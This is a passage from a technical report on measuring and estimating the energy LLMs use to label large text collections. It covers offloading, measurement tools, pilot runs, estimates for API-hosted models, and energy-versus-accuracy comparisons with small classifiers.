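In *Layer-wise CPU-GPU Scheduling for LLM Inference on Memory-Limited Consumer GPUs*, Sugiura, Tokusashi and Matsutani (2026) directly compared offloading methods on a consumer computer. They ran OPT-30B, an older 30-billion-parameter model that needs over 60 GB of memory, on an RTX 5090 with 32 GB. They used a watt-hour meter, sampling power once a second. Each test was a single request with a 1,024-token prompt and a 32-token answer. The running times below are calculated from their power and energy figures.

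| Method | Average power | Energy, relative to the lowest | Running time, relative to the shortest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sugiura and colleagues' method | 273 W | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| SplitGen: part on the GPU, the rest on the CPU | 262 W | 2.7 | 2.8 |
| Accelerate: layers copied to the GPU when needed | 219 W | 3.1 | 3.9 |
| CPU only | 193 W | 4.6 | 6.5 |
| DeepSpeed: layers copied to the GPU when needed | 199 W | 4.9 | 6.7 |

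The same model on the same computer used up to 4.9 times as much energy depending only on the offloading software. The methods that drew the least power used the most energy because they took longer. With Accelerate, copying layers to the GPU took about 98% of decode time. Sugiura and colleagues saved most of that time by having the CPU compute some layers while the software copied the next ones. Their method does this only during decode, so it would help less with a three-token label than with a 32-token answer.

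A software setting can also affect running time. Copying one layer of OPT-30B took 28 milliseconds from pinned memory, which the operating system keeps in a fixed place so that the GPU can read it directly, but 80 milliseconds from ordinary memory.

Storing the model at lower precision often avoids offloading. At 4 bits, a 70-billion-parameter model takes up about 35 GB and fits on an 80 GB card. Stuhlmann and colleagues tested this approach on 24 GB cards, where a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model at 4 bits took up 18.4 GB. It answered 79% of multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with 69% for the 7-billion-parameter version at 16 bits, but used 33 joules per token instead of 18. The larger model still has more arithmetic to do, even when it is compressed to fit in memory.

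### How offloading distorts the estimate

Offloading moves work away from the GPU, so main memory and the CPU use part of the energy instead. Software measures GPU energy use best, and many tools rely on assumptions for memory and the CPU.

The GH200 also reports the energy of the whole module, so Yang and Armour could compare that with the GPU reading. The module used 1.1 to 1.25 times as much energy as the GPU and its memory without offloading, and 1.4 to 1.5 times as much with it. A GPU reading alone therefore understates the energy penalty of offloading, which would be roughly 10 to 35% larger for the whole module.

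CodeCarbon has a similar weakness because it uses a constant power figure for main memory, even when 25 GB moves from memory to the GPU every second. Without RAPL, its machine-mode formula also counts a processor with a TDP of 65 watts at 40% load as drawing only about 10 watts. CodeCarbon will therefore usually underestimate energy use by a larger percentage for an offloaded model than for one that fits on the GPU.

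A static estimate, which multiplies running time by the hardware's power limit, can be too high. The GH200 has a power limit of 900 watts, but its GPU and GPU memory drew only 200 to 250 watts during offloading, so a static estimate would overstate their energy use about fourfold.

### Running time as a stand-in for energy

Anyone who knows a machine's average power can estimate energy with a clock. Zschache and Hartwig fitted a formula to 44 results from the H100 cluster:

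energy in Wh ≈ (0.1 + 0.09 × number of GPUs) × seconds

Multiplying both terms by 3,600 converts them to watts. The formula describes a machine that draws 360 watts regardless of how many GPUs the job uses, plus 324 watts for each GPU. The total is 684 watts for one GPU and 1,008 watts for two.

The two terms do not correspond to the power of particular components. On the A30 cluster, the same method gave 284 watts plus 194 watts per GPU, although an A30 cannot draw more than 165 watts. The per-GPU term must also include some CPU and memory power, perhaps because jobs with more GPUs reserved more of the machine.

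The formula explains 99.8% of the variation in energy, but this is less reassuring than it sounds. The fitting method gives most weight to the runs with the highest energy, which were reasoning models that ran for up to two hours. Applied to individual runs on the H100 cluster, the formula is often well off:

| Model | GPUs | Seconds | Formula | CodeCarbon | Error of formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
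| Linear classifier on embeddings | 1 | 1.6 | 0.31 Wh | 0.12 Wh | +160% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 | 36.9 | 7.0 Wh | 5.9 Wh | +20% |
| Phi 3.5 MoE | 2 | 55.5 | 15.5 Wh | 11.0 Wh | +41% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 2 | 161.6 | 45.2 Wh | 48.6 Wh | −7% |
| Reasoning distillate of Llama 8B | 1 | 517.8 | 98 Wh | 80 Wh | +24% |
| Reasoning distillate of Llama 70B | 2 | 2,543 | 712 Wh | 702 Wh | +1% |

The formula can distinguish a 6 Wh job from a 700 Wh job, but it is too rough to compare two models of similar size and unsuitable for a small classifier. Its terms also changed when Zschache and Hartwig repeated the exercise with four other sets of texts: the fixed term ranged from 144 to 187 watts and the per-GPU term from 414 to 439 watts.

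Running time is a better proxy for energy when less changes between runs. *Towards Green AI* reports correlations of 0.989 to 1.000 between running time and energy across compressed versions of three models on four benchmarks. *Towards Sustainable NLP* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.996 for one Mistral model on fixed hardware. A high correlation shows that energy rises steadily with time, but converting seconds into watt-hours still requires measuring average power once.

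Running time is a misleading guide to energy use when a GPU's power draw changes. Maliakel, Ilager and Brandic (2025), in *Characterizing LLM Inference Energy-Performance Tradeoffs across Workloads and GPU Scaling*, lowered a GPU's clock speed from 2,842 to 180 megahertz. Energy use fell by 42% on average, while responses took only 1 to 6% longer, so an estimate based on running time alone would have shown a slight increase. Their models spent 77 to 91% of the time in decode (generating output), which depends mainly on memory speed. Labelling consists mostly of prefill (processing input), so a lower clock speed would probably slow it down more and save less energy.

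Comparing the energy use of a CPU and a GPU requires both power draw and running time. In *A Measurement Study of LLM Inference Trade-offs Across Edge Continuum Hardware* (2026), a server drew less power running the model on its CPU than on its GPU, but used more energy because it took much longer.

Running time is therefore a reasonable substitute for energy when the machine, number of GPUs, model, batch size and power settings all stay the same, as they do in the later stages of one long labelling job. These conditions don't hold when comparing an LLM with a small classifier, because the model changes.

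### Loading the model and leaving it loaded

Before labelling starts, the computer has to load the model into the GPU's memory. Zschache and Hartwig left out the energy this uses because its share becomes negligible over a large collection, but it is not negligible in a short pilot.

In *The Model Parking Tax* (2026), Vadari recorded an H100's power once a second while it loaded Qwen2.5 7B. Loading took 29.7 seconds. The GPU drew about 71 watts for 22 of those seconds, while the CPU prepared the files, and then peaked at 124 watts. It used about 0.7 Wh during loading. This would add 3.7 Wh per 1,000 labels to a job of 189 documents, but less than 0.001 Wh per 1,000 labels to a job of a million documents.

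*Breaking the Ice* (2026) reports that in vLLM the time to load a model's parameters rises in direct proportion to the model's size in memory. Startup time also depends on the software. In Stuhlmann and colleagues' tests, the program LMDeploy started in about 15 seconds on one card, while another program, TGI, took more than 260 seconds on a different card.

Leaving a model loaded after the job ends can use more energy than loading it. Vadari found that an idle H100 drew 72 watts with no program attached and 122 watts with one, regardless of the size of the loaded model. Leaving the server running for 12 hours overnight would therefore use about 1.5 kWh on the GPU alone. At the 2 to 3 Wh per 1,000 labels estimated earlier for an 8-billion-parameter model, that is enough to label at least half a million short documents. Shutting down the serving program removes the extra 50 watts. On recent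 drivers, the setting CUDA_DISABLE_PERF_BOOST saves nearly as much while keeping the model loaded. Vadari found that it delayed the first request by about 0.15 seconds but did not slow the ones after it.

### Differences between identical runs

Repeating the same job on the same machine also gives different figures. The spread depends heavily on how well the researchers control the conditions:

- Bhimani and colleagues used dedicated machines, fixed prompts and measuring periods of at least ten minutes. The speed of their repeats differed by a median of 0.4%.
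- Yang and Armour let the models generate answers with some randomness, so the length of the answers changed. Energy differed by a median of 7% between repeats of the same benchmark.
- Zschache and Hartwig used shared clusters, different texts in each run and running times as short as a hundredth of a second. They report that energy varied by less than 0.2 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, which allows a factor of up to 1.6.

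Other people's jobs cause some of this variation. *Energy-Conscious LLM Decoding* (2025) reports that identical runs on a server with two A100s sometimes differed considerably in time and energy when other users had jobs on it. The researchers then moved all their tests to a server that nobody else was using. Jobs on the same server compete for the CPU, main memory and the link to the GPU, so the labelling job itself may use more energy. A tool that measures the whole machine also counts the other users' electricity by mistake.

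Two cards of the same model can also differ. *GEM* (2026) attributes this to small manufacturing variations and to temperature, which depends on the card's position in the server and on cooling. The same cards were fastest and slowest at every batch size, and the gap between them widened with larger batches. *PACER* (2026) cites earlier studies that found consistent differences between cards but very little variation over time on any one card. Repeating a test on one card will therefore make the figure look more certain than it is for a job that runs on dozens of cards.

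### From a pilot run to the whole collection

A pilot run on a few thousand documents can predict the energy needed to label millions if the pilot resembles the full job. The most common mistake is choosing pilot documents that are shorter or longer than the rest.

Energy use follows the amount of text more closely than the number of documents. On Bhimani and colleagues' DGX Spark, prompt processing time rose almost linearly between 128 and 8,192 tokens. *EdgeReasoning* (2025) reports that a small NVIDIA computer also drew more power during prefill as prompts got longer, so running time alone would underestimate the energy for long documents. Sorting the collection into bands by length and measuring each band separately is safer.

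A pilot could follow these steps:

1. Count the tokens in every document and divide the collection into a few length bands.
2. Set up the machine, software, precision and batch size exactly as for the full job.
3. Load the model and label some documents without measuring, so that the software finishes its start-up work. *Pimp My LLM* (2026) describes a warm-up of this kind that used the longest prompts, and Bhimani and colleagues warmed up for at least two minutes.
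4. Label a random sample from each band for at least ten minutes, and record energy, time and the number of documents.
5. Stop the software, start it again and repeat the whole test at least three times. If the full job will run on several cards, use a different card each time.

Suppose that a research group wants to label 10 million documents and that its pilot gives these averages:

| Prompt length | Share of documents | Energy per document | Contribution to the average |
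|---|---|---|---|
| Under 500 tokens | 70% | 10 J | 7.0 J |
| 500 to 2,000 tokens | 25% | 35 J | 8.75 J |
| Over 2,000 tokens | 5% | 150 J | 7.5 J |
| All documents | 100% | | 23.25 J |

The total is 10 million × 23.25 J = 232.5 million joules, or about 65 kWh. The longest 5% of documents account for nearly a third of it. If the group had tested only short documents, it would have predicted 28 kWh.

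The repeats provide the range. Suppose that the three averages were 21.75, 23.25 and 24.75 joules per document, which is 60, 65 and 69 kWh for the collection. Three results are few, and the true average could easily lie outside them. The standard formula for a 95% confidence interval takes this into account:

mean ± t × standard deviation ÷ √(number of repeats)

Here the standard deviation is 1.5 joules, and t is 4.3 for three repeats. The interval is 23.25 ± 3.7 joules, or 54–75 kWh for the whole collection. With ten repeats and the same standard deviation, t falls to 2.26 and the interval narrows to 62–68 kWh.

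Repeating a measurement does not reveal an error that is the same every time. If the group used CodeCarbon on a computer like Fischer's workstation, where the software's readings were 20 to 30% below the meter's, the electricity drawn from the socket would be about 81 to 92 kWh instead of 65. Combining this with the uncertainty from the three repeats gives a range of 68 to 107 kWh.

The energy used early in the full job is a check on the forecast. Labelling the first 100,000 documents, taken in random order, should use about 0.65 kWh, measured with the same software. If it uses less than 0.54 kWh or more than 0.75 kWh, the documents or the machine probably differ from those in the pilot.

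## Estimating the energy of models reached through an API

Much bulk labelling runs on a company's hosted model, which the user's program reaches through an application programming interface (API). The API returns a label and a count of billed tokens but no power reading, and CodeCarbon running on the user's laptop records only the laptop's energy use. Estimates of the hosted model's energy use start from a figure from the provider, the token count, the model's speed, or assumptions about the hardware.

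### What providers disclose

No major provider publishes the energy its models use per token, according to *Accounting for Purchased Artificial Intelligence Inference in Corporate Greenhouse Gas Inventories* (Llopis-Garcia, 2026), which sets out a method for companies that report emissions from AI services they buy. As of October 2026, the carbon dashboards that AWS, Google and Microsoft offer their cloud customers did not show AI use by model. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document energy consumption, but the documents go to regulators.

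Google has given the most detailed figure. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reported that the median text prompt to Gemini Apps, Google's chat assistant, used 0.24 Wh in May 2025. Google measured power at the machines' power supplies, added it up over at least a day and divided by the number of prompts.

| Part of the system | Wh per median prompt |
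|---|---|
| AI chips at work | 0.14 |
| CPU and memory of the same machines | 0.06 |
| Spare machines kept ready | 0.02 |
| Cooling and other data-centre overhead | 0.02 |
| Total | 0.24 |

The total is about 1.7 times the energy used by the active AI chips. It includes the smaller models that route and rank prompts but excludes training, data storage, the network outside the data centre and the user's device. Elsworth and colleagues got 0.10 Wh when they counted only the chips, and only in the most efficient tenth of data centres.

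Elsworth and colleagues calculated the "median" energy per prompt in an unusual way. They averaged the energy per prompt for each model behind the assistant, ranked the models by that average, and reported the average for the model that served the middle prompt. The figure therefore doesn't show how energy use differs between short and long prompts.

Google's figure of 0.03 grams of CO2e per prompt uses the market-based method, which takes its clean-energy purchases into account. Electricity accounts for 0.023 grams of that figure, based on 94 grams of CO2e per kWh after those purchases. It would account for 0.083 grams at 345 grams per kWh, which was the average for the grids that supply Google.

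Other companies have disclosed less. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in June 2025 that an average ChatGPT query uses about 0.34 Wh, but he did not explain the calculation. Mistral, a French AI company, reported 1.14 grams of CO2e for a 400-token reply but did not give the length of the prompt. Llopis-Garcia's review, revised in autumn 2026, lists no newer provider figure. Google reported that its energy per median prompt fell 33-fold in the year to May 2025, so all three companies' figures may be far from those for current models.

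### Why a chat prompt is a poor stand-in for a label

Google does not state how many tokens its median prompt or reply contained. *LLMCO2* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports medians from public Microsoft Azure logs of about 1,020 prompt tokens and 129 generated tokens for chat, and 1,500 and 13 for code completion. A labelling request looks much more like code completion, with a long input and a tiny output, so most of the decode energy in a chat figure does not apply to it.

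A chat service has to answer within seconds at any hour, so Google keeps spare machines running. A labelling job can usually wait until the provider has free capacity.

### EcoLogits and the output token

EcoLogits, the package that CodeCarbon's developers recommend for hosted models, is a Python library that a programmer adds to the program sending the requests. It estimates the impact of each request in roughly four steps, which Llopis-Garcia and RESET's *Ecologits Estimates Resource Consumption of Language Models* describe:

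1. Start from measurements of open models, in which energy per token rises in proportion to the number of parameters.
2. For a closed model, assume a range of parameter counts, pieced together from leaks and estimates of what the model cost to develop.
3. Multiply the energy per output token for a model of that size by the number of output tokens, and add an allowance for the rest of the server and the data centre.
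4. Convert the energy to emissions with a country's electricity mix, or the world's if the user has not chosen a country.

Because the assumed model sizes vary, the energy estimates vary widely. Elsworth and colleagues quote an older version of the EcoLogits calculator, which gave between 1.83 and 6.95 Wh for a 50-token reply. Since November 2025, EcoLogits has taken its energy per token from the ML.ENERGY Leaderboard, a public benchmark of open models.

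For labelling, the greater weakness is in step 3, because EcoLogits assigns energy only to output tokens. A 300-token prompt and an 8,000-token prompt get the same estimate if both answers are three tokens long. This causes little error for chat, because the benchmark's energy per output token already includes the energy used to read its chat prompts, which contain about one input token for each output token. A labelling request may have a hundred input tokens for each output token.

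### Screening 2,606 interviews

LaTeX Ninja's *Guesstimating Environmental Impacts of LLM Workflows* (April 2026), a blog post by one of the researchers, describes how a digital-humanities team used EcoLogits to estimate the footprint of screening interviews for a dataset drawn from several oral-history collections. The team compared screening 2,606 interviews by hand with screening them with several LLMs under different prompts. The available tools did not transfer well to a real research set-up, so the team dropped part of its plan and wrote its own small program, modelled on them.

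The post calls its results "guesstimates" because small changes in the assumptions can change them greatly, and it gives no total for the energy used. The team's working paper dates from July 2025, before EcoLogits switched to its current measurements, so the same calculation would probably give different results today. If the prompts contained whole interview transcripts, counting only output tokens would have missed most of the computation.

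The post argues that a footprint means little unless it is compared with that of the activity it replaces. For labelling text, that activity would be the hours people spend reading at their own computers, which also use electricity.

### Matching closed models to open ones

CLEER (Closed-model Latent Energy Estimation Range), released in September 2026, estimates a closed model's energy use from evidence about its speed instead of a guess about its size. It comes from the Sustainable AI Group, a consultancy. Trellis' *Former Salesforce sustainability exec starts AI consulting practice* reports that Boris Gamazaychikov, formerly of Salesforce, and the AI researcher Sasha Luccioni founded the group.

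Sustainable AI Group's *CLEER Dashboard* describes more than 2,400 test runs of open models on known hardware, covering over 425 million tokens. For each closed model, the method finds the five most similar open models among those measured. It then uses the closed model's published speed and response time to estimate how many requests the provider is probably handling at once, and reads the energy per token from the open models' measured power curves.

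CLEER assumes that a closed model uses as much energy as an open model that runs at the same speed. A provider could reach that speed by running a larger model on more chips, or in smaller batches, and would then use more energy than CLEER estimates.

The dashboard gives results for whole chat and coding sessions, so users cannot apply the public figures directly to a labelling job, but the consultancy supplies per-token factors on request. The default settings are pessimistic for many locations because they assume a PUE of 1.45 and electricity from gas generators at the data centre, at 640 grams of CO2e per kWh.

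### Estimates from hardware and throughput

Another approach is to assume a server and calculate how much energy it uses for each token:

energy per token = server power × PUE ÷ tokens per second

According to Llopis-Garcia's figures, a server with eight H100s draws about 6,000 watts when it runs a large open model and generates about 2,600 tokens a second. At a PUE of 1.2, that is 2.8 J per token, or 0.77 Wh per 1,000 tokens. If the provider's batches were half as full, speed would fall by more than power draw, and the energy per token could nearly double.

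In *Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling* (2026), Oviedo and other researchers at Microsoft used a model of this kind to estimate the energy use of very large LLMs under realistic conditions. The median was 0.31 Wh per query, and the middle half of the results fell between 0.16 and 0.60 Wh. The median is close to Google's 0.24 Wh, but the agreement is weaker than it looks because the published figures differ in boundary, workload and unit, as Mytton points out in *Energy use of AI inference*.

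Vartziotis and colleagues, whose arithmetic-based estimates appeared in the earlier worked example, compared their formula with measurements of four models of 8 to 72 billion parameters and found errors of 5% to 27%. This is a weak test because they had tuned the formula on measurements from the same study. The formula also needs the number of parameters, which providers of closed models rarely disclose, and doubling the assumed number roughly doubles the energy estimate.

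Fu and colleagues trained a neural network to predict energy from the model's design, the request and the type of GPU. Such a tool would suit a provider, which knows all three.

A customer who has only an invoice can estimate emissions by multiplying the amount spent by an average emission factor for computer services. Llopis-Garcia compares this method with a token-based estimate for 120 million tokens of GPT-4o, which cost 465 euros. The spending-based estimate is 44.7 kg of CO2e, and the token-based estimate is 5.4 kg.

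### One job, two estimates

Suppose a researcher sends a million documents to a large closed model, with a 300-token prompt and a 3-token answer for each, as in the earlier example. Llopis-Garcia estimates a closed model's energy use from the average of measured open models in the same size class. For the largest class, that average is 0.878 Wh per 1,000 output tokens on H100s, which includes the rest of the server, spare machines and a PUE of 1.2.

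Counting only the output tokens, as EcoLogits does, gives:

1,000,000 × 3 tokens × 0.878 Wh ÷ 1,000 ≈ 2.6 kWh

Llopis-Garcia also counts the input, treating each input token as 0.30 of an output token. The result has to be divided by 1.339, because the benchmark's energy figure already includes some prompt reading:

effective tokens = (output + 0.30 × input) ÷ 1.339

(3 + 0.30 × 300) ÷ 1.339 ≈ 69.5

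1,000,000 × 69.5 tokens × 0.878 Wh ÷ 1,000 ≈ 61 kWh

The two estimates differ by a factor of 23, although both use the same energy measurements. For a 10,000-token interview transcript with a 50-token answer, the factor would be 46.

The table adds other estimates for the same million documents. One kilowatt-hour per million documents equals one watt-hour per 1,000 labels, so each number is the same in either unit. The estimates were calculated without labelling the documents, so there is no accuracy to report.

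| Estimate | kWh per million documents |
|---|---|
| Output tokens only, large model | 2.6 |
| Input and output, small model | 5.0 |
| Input and output, mid-sized model | 16 |
| Input and output, large model | 61 |
| Google's chat figure, scaled to the length of the request | 40 |
| Google's chat figure, used once per document | 240 |

The scaled version of Google's figure is based on the assumption that the median prompt resembled Llopis-Garcia's typical chat exchange, which has 928 input tokens and 282 output tokens. That exchange comes to 418 effective tokens, six times as many as the labelling request.

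The ratio of energy per input token to energy per output token matters more for labelling than for almost any other use of an LLM, and sources disagree about it. Vellaisamy and colleagues measured about 0.025 with 16 requests at a time. Llopis-Garcia takes 0.30 from an ML.ENERGY experiment that ran prefill and decode on separate GPUs. Vartziotis and colleagues assume 1.2 for short prompts. The ratio rises with batch size because batching mainly saves decode energy, so a busy commercial service is probably nearer to 0.30 than to 0.025. The output-only estimate is therefore almost certainly too low for labelling.

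Prefix caching could lower the 61 kWh estimate. If 200 of the 300 prompt tokens were shared instructions and the provider reused them, the total would fall to 28 kWh using Llopis-Garcia's weight of 0.05 for a cached token. No published measurement supports that weight.

Model size is another large unknown. When a closed model's size is secret, Llopis-Garcia assigns it to a size class by the provider's price tier, and moving from the small class to the large one multiplies the estimated energy by 12. The class averages also assume an efficient server. Averaging over every tested set-up that was fast enough for chat, instead of taking the most efficient one, would multiply the large-model figure by 2.4. Llopis-Garcia has not tested the method against metered energy.

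Science News' *How much energy does your AI prompt use?* reports tests by Maximilian Dauner and Gudrun Socher in which reasoning models produced about 544 more tokens per multiple-choice question than standard models. With that many extra tokens per document, the two ways of counting give similar estimates for the million documents: 480 kWh with the output-only method and 417 kWh with Llopis-Garcia's. The estimate should use the billed number of output tokens, which includes hidden reasoning, because the visible label contains very few of them.

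### Comparing a hosted model with a local one

API estimates and CodeCarbon readings usually have different system boundaries, so comparing them directly can make the hosted model look worse than it is.

| | CodeCarbon, local run | Google's disclosure | EcoLogits | CLEER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the prompt | Yes | Yes | Only as part of the output rate | Yes |
| CPU and memory | Yes, often estimated | Yes, measured | Yes, estimated | Yes, estimated |
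| Spare machines | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Cooling | No, by default | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Making the hardware | No | Yes, in emissions | Yes | Yes |
| Default carbon intensity | Local grid | Google's purchased electricity | World average | On-site gas |

Some energy figures for locally run models cover even less. Boettiger publishes figures for models that a research lab runs on its own cluster, but they come only from the GPUs' power sensors, so they leave out the CPU, memory and cooling.

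Suppose a mid-sized open model labels the same million documents on a local server, and CodeCarbon reports 6 kWh, of which the GPU used 5. The hosted mid-sized model, at 16.4 kWh, seems to use 2.7 times as much. To put the two on the same basis:

1. Compare electricity first, and apply one carbon intensity to both afterwards. The same kilowatt-hour causes 94 grams of CO2e at Google's market-based rate and 640 at CLEER's default.
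2. Replace CodeCarbon's CPU and memory figures with an allowance for the whole server. Llopis-Garcia and CLEER both multiply GPU energy by 1.5, which gives 7.5 kWh. A reading from a wall meter is better, as Fischer's tests showed.
3. Multiply by the PUE of the local building. At 1.2, the total is 9 kWh.
4. Add the time the local server spends switched on but idle. The API estimate includes 10% for this, and the same 10% brings the local total to 9.9 kWh.
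5. Leave the emissions from making the hardware and training the model out of both figures, or include them in both.

The hosted model's estimated energy use is now about 1.7 times the local model's. Dividing the API estimate by 1.98, the product of its three allowances, and comparing the result with CodeCarbon's GPU figure gives the same ratio. The difference is still too small to show which model uses less electricity, because the hosted estimate would be 5 kWh if the model belonged in the small class and 61 kWh if in the large one.

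## Measured comparisons of large models and small classifiers

An energy figure helps in choosing a model only if it is reported with the model's accuracy on the same texts. Zschache and Hartwig made the broadest comparison of this kind, running six simple classifiers and eleven LLMs on five sets of texts and measuring energy with CodeCarbon on H100 servers.

### Comments on a nuclear waste site

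The most accurate model on the nuclear waste comments, which fall into 14 categories, was the linear classifier on sentence embeddings, which scored 0.57. The best LLM, Qwen 2.5 72B, scored 0.51 and used about 257 Wh per 1,000 labels, compared with 0.6 Wh for the classifier. A simpler linear classifier, which only counted two- and three-letter sequences in each comment, scored 0.41, higher than six of the eleven LLMs. It took about a hundredth of a second for all 189 comments.

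The comparison favoured the classifiers, which had 189 labelled comments to learn from. Zschache and Hartwig gave the LLMs only the category names, without explaining how "geoWK" differed from "Anwendung geoWK" ("application of geoWK"). They write that in a real project they would add background on the data and the categories. Definitions and a few example comments might well have closed the six-point gap. But an agency with no labelled comments cannot train the classifier.

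The test was also small. The whole collection has 378 comments, so six points correspond to about 23 of them. Zschache and Hartwig report that the linear classifier's lead over every other model is statistically significant, based on ten random splits of the collection. But the ten test sets overlap heavily, because each contains half of the same 378 comments, so the significance test makes the lead look more certain than it is.

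### Four public datasets

The LLMs did better on four widely used datasets: news articles labelled by topic (AG News), Yelp reviews by star rating, Rotten Tomatoes film reviews as positive or negative, and short messages by emotion. Zschache and Hartwig drew 200 training texts and 200 test texts from each dataset, ten times. The table gives accuracy, followed by energy in Wh per 1,000 labels. Where models tied on accuracy, it shows the one that used the least energy.

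| Texts | Linear classifier on embeddings | Most accurate ordinary LLM | Most accurate reasoning distillate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear waste comments | 0.57, 0.6 Wh | Qwen 2.5 72B: 0.51, 257 Wh | Llama 70B: 0.46, 3,715 Wh |
| AG News | 0.83, 0.01 Wh | Llama 3.1 70B: 0.88, 171 Wh | Qwen 14B: 0.83, 569 Wh |
| Yelp | 0.43, 0.2 Wh | Qwen 2.5 72B: 0.68, 191 Wh | Llama 70B: 0.67, 3,535 Wh |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 0.79, 0.05 Wh | Jamba Mini 1.5: 0.91, 42 Wh | Llama 70B: 0.90, 2,554 Wh |
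| Emotion | 0.59, under 0.05 Wh | Phi 3.5 MoE: 0.60, 44 Wh | Llama 70B: 0.61, 3,352 Wh |

On AG News, Llama 3.1 70B was five points more accurate than the linear classifier. It used 34.15 Wh for 200 texts, and the classifier used 0.0021 Wh. For a million news articles:

34.15 Wh ÷ 200 × 1,000,000 ≈ 171 kWh

0.0021 Wh ÷ 200 × 1,000,000 ≈ 10.5 Wh

Llama used about 16,000 times as much energy as the classifier, but the classifier's figure of 0.0021 Wh is probably too small to be reliable. At the 259 watts it averaged on the nuclear waste comments, the classifier would use that much energy in about 0.03 seconds, which is far too short for CodeCarbon to measure reliably. The classifier also used 60 times as much energy per text on those comments as on the articles, and differences in length cannot explain this because no comment was longer than 512 tokens. At this higher rate, the classifier would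 need about 0.64 kWh for a million articles, and Llama would use 270 times as much.

Llama's five extra percentage points of accuracy would mean 50,000 more correct labels in a million, at about 3.4 Wh per extra correct label. Labelling all million texts would cause about 81 kg of CO2e emissions at the world average of 475 grams per kWh.

LLMs had their clearest advantage on Yelp, where even the least accurate of the eleven beat the linear classifier by 13 points. Predicting the exact number of stars is hard to learn from 200 examples, but an LLM has already seen a great deal of text that expresses approval and disappointment. A large model was not essential, as Qwen 2.5 7B reached 0.60 with 23 Wh per 1,000 labels, about an eighth of the energy the 72-billion-parameter version used to reach 0.68. On the emotion dataset, the best models of each type were within two points of each other, so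 the LLMs' extra energy use brought almost no improvement.

Qwen 2.5 7B scored 0.01 on AG News, where guessing among the four topics would give about 0.25, probably because it answered in a form that the scoring program did not recognise. It still used 21 Wh per 1,000 texts. Checking a few dozen answers by hand before a long run would have revealed the problem.

The reasoning distillates of Llama 70B used 14 to 20 times as much energy as the ordinary model. They were less accurate on three datasets, equal on Yelp and three points better on emotion. The 8-billion-parameter distillate did better, beating the ordinary Llama 3.1 8B on four of the five datasets, by 11 points on AG News. But the ordinary 70B model was more accurate still on AG News (0.88 against 0.82) and used little more than half the energy of the small distillate. For that task, a larger model was a better use of extra energy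 than a reasoning one.

### LLMs that handle one text at a time

Llama 3.1 8B labelled about five comments a second on an H100. That is roughly the rate expected when a program sends each comment only after the previous one is answered, so the LLM figures above are probably much higher than they need to be.

Walser and colleagues measured how much energy batching can save with 11 models of up to 8 billion parameters on an NVIDIA L4 GPU. Going from one request at a time to the best batch size cut energy per page by 38% to 85% without reducing accuracy. Most of the saving for Qwen3 8B came by batches of 10, which cut energy per page from 39.5 mWh to 9.8 mWh, while batches of 60 cut it to 6.9 mWh. Energy use for Qwen3-VL 8B, the largest model that reads page images, stopped falling at batches of 10 because the model nearly filled the GPU's memory.

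An 85% saving would cut Llama 3.1 70B's energy use on AG News from 171 Wh to about 26 Wh per 1,000 labels, which is still about 40 times the linear classifier's energy use at its higher rate. Unbatched serving can therefore account for much of the measured gap on this task, but not all of it.

### Trained classifiers and untrained LLMs

*LLMs or Naive Bayes?* (Sada, Mishin and colleagues, 2026) tested five LLMs newer than Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, which date from 2024. These LLMs have 27 billion to a trillion parameters. The paper also trained its classifiers on about 10,000 labelled texts instead of 200. The simplest classifier, Complement Naive Bayes, classifies texts by the words and word pairs typical of each category and trains in under a second on an ordinary CPU.

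On AG News, Naive Bayes scored 0.891 and the LLMs between 0.832 and 0.890. On 20 Newsgroups, a collection of discussion posts on 20 topics, Naive Bayes scored 0.712 and the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.6 scored 0.718. The LLMs were clearly ahead only at sorting Amazon reviews into positive and negative, where they scored 0.974 to 0.980 and Naive Bayes scored 0.882. The larger LLMs were no more accurate than the 27-billion-parameter one on AG News, and the 397-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 was worse on both topic datasets.

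Given these results, much of Llama's five-point lead on AG News in Zschache and Hartwig's test was probably due to the simple classifiers having too few training examples. The best simple classifier reached 0.83 with 200 training texts, while a cruder one reached 0.89 with 10,000. Sada and colleagues also measured how accuracy changed with the number of training labels. Naive Bayes needed about 10,000 labels to match the 27-billion-parameter LLM on 20 Newsgroups, and came close to it with the same number on AG News. On Amazon reviews, it did not match the LLM with up to 10,000 labels.

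The comparison is still uneven, because the LLMs had no training on these tasks. When Sada and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model as a classifier, it scored 0.933 on AG News and 0.763 on 20 Newsgroups, the best results on both. Although it classifies in a single pass without generating text, it took 42 milliseconds per text on AG News when processing one text at a time, compared with 5.4 for DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT with 66 million parameters. Fine-tuning an LLM also uses more energy. *EURO-5K* reports about 0.2 kWh for one training run of an LLM and about 0.07 kWh for five runs of BERT.

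Sada and colleagues measured the GPU's power with NVML, but only for small models that they ran on their own machines. The energy figures here are calculated from their power and speed measurements on a computer with an RTX 3090:

| Model | Energy per 1,000 texts | Accuracy on AG News |
|---|---|---|
| Complement Naive Bayes, on the CPU | 0.005 Wh | 0.891 |
| DistilBERT, trained on the same labels | 0.06 Wh | 0.906 |
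| OLMo-2 1B, a small LLM | 0.47 Wh | not tested |
| Qwen3.6 27B, on a shared server | not measured | 0.890 |

No LLM in the table has both an energy figure and an accuracy. Sada and colleagues measured the large models' accuracy on a shared server, where they could not tell how much power their own requests used. The time per answer, 9 to 32 seconds including the reasoning, is a poor guide to energy because the server may have been handling many other requests at the same time. A 27-billion-parameter model that reasons before answering would almost certainly use far more energy than OLMo's 0.47 Wh.

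The figure for Naive Bayes is also rough. Sada and colleagues could not read RAPL and assumed that the CPU drew its TDP of about 150 watts, which is probably too high. Their speed test left out the work of splitting the texts into tokens. Either way, the classifier uses very little energy. At 0.005 Wh per 1,000 texts, it would label 10 million documents with about 50 Wh.

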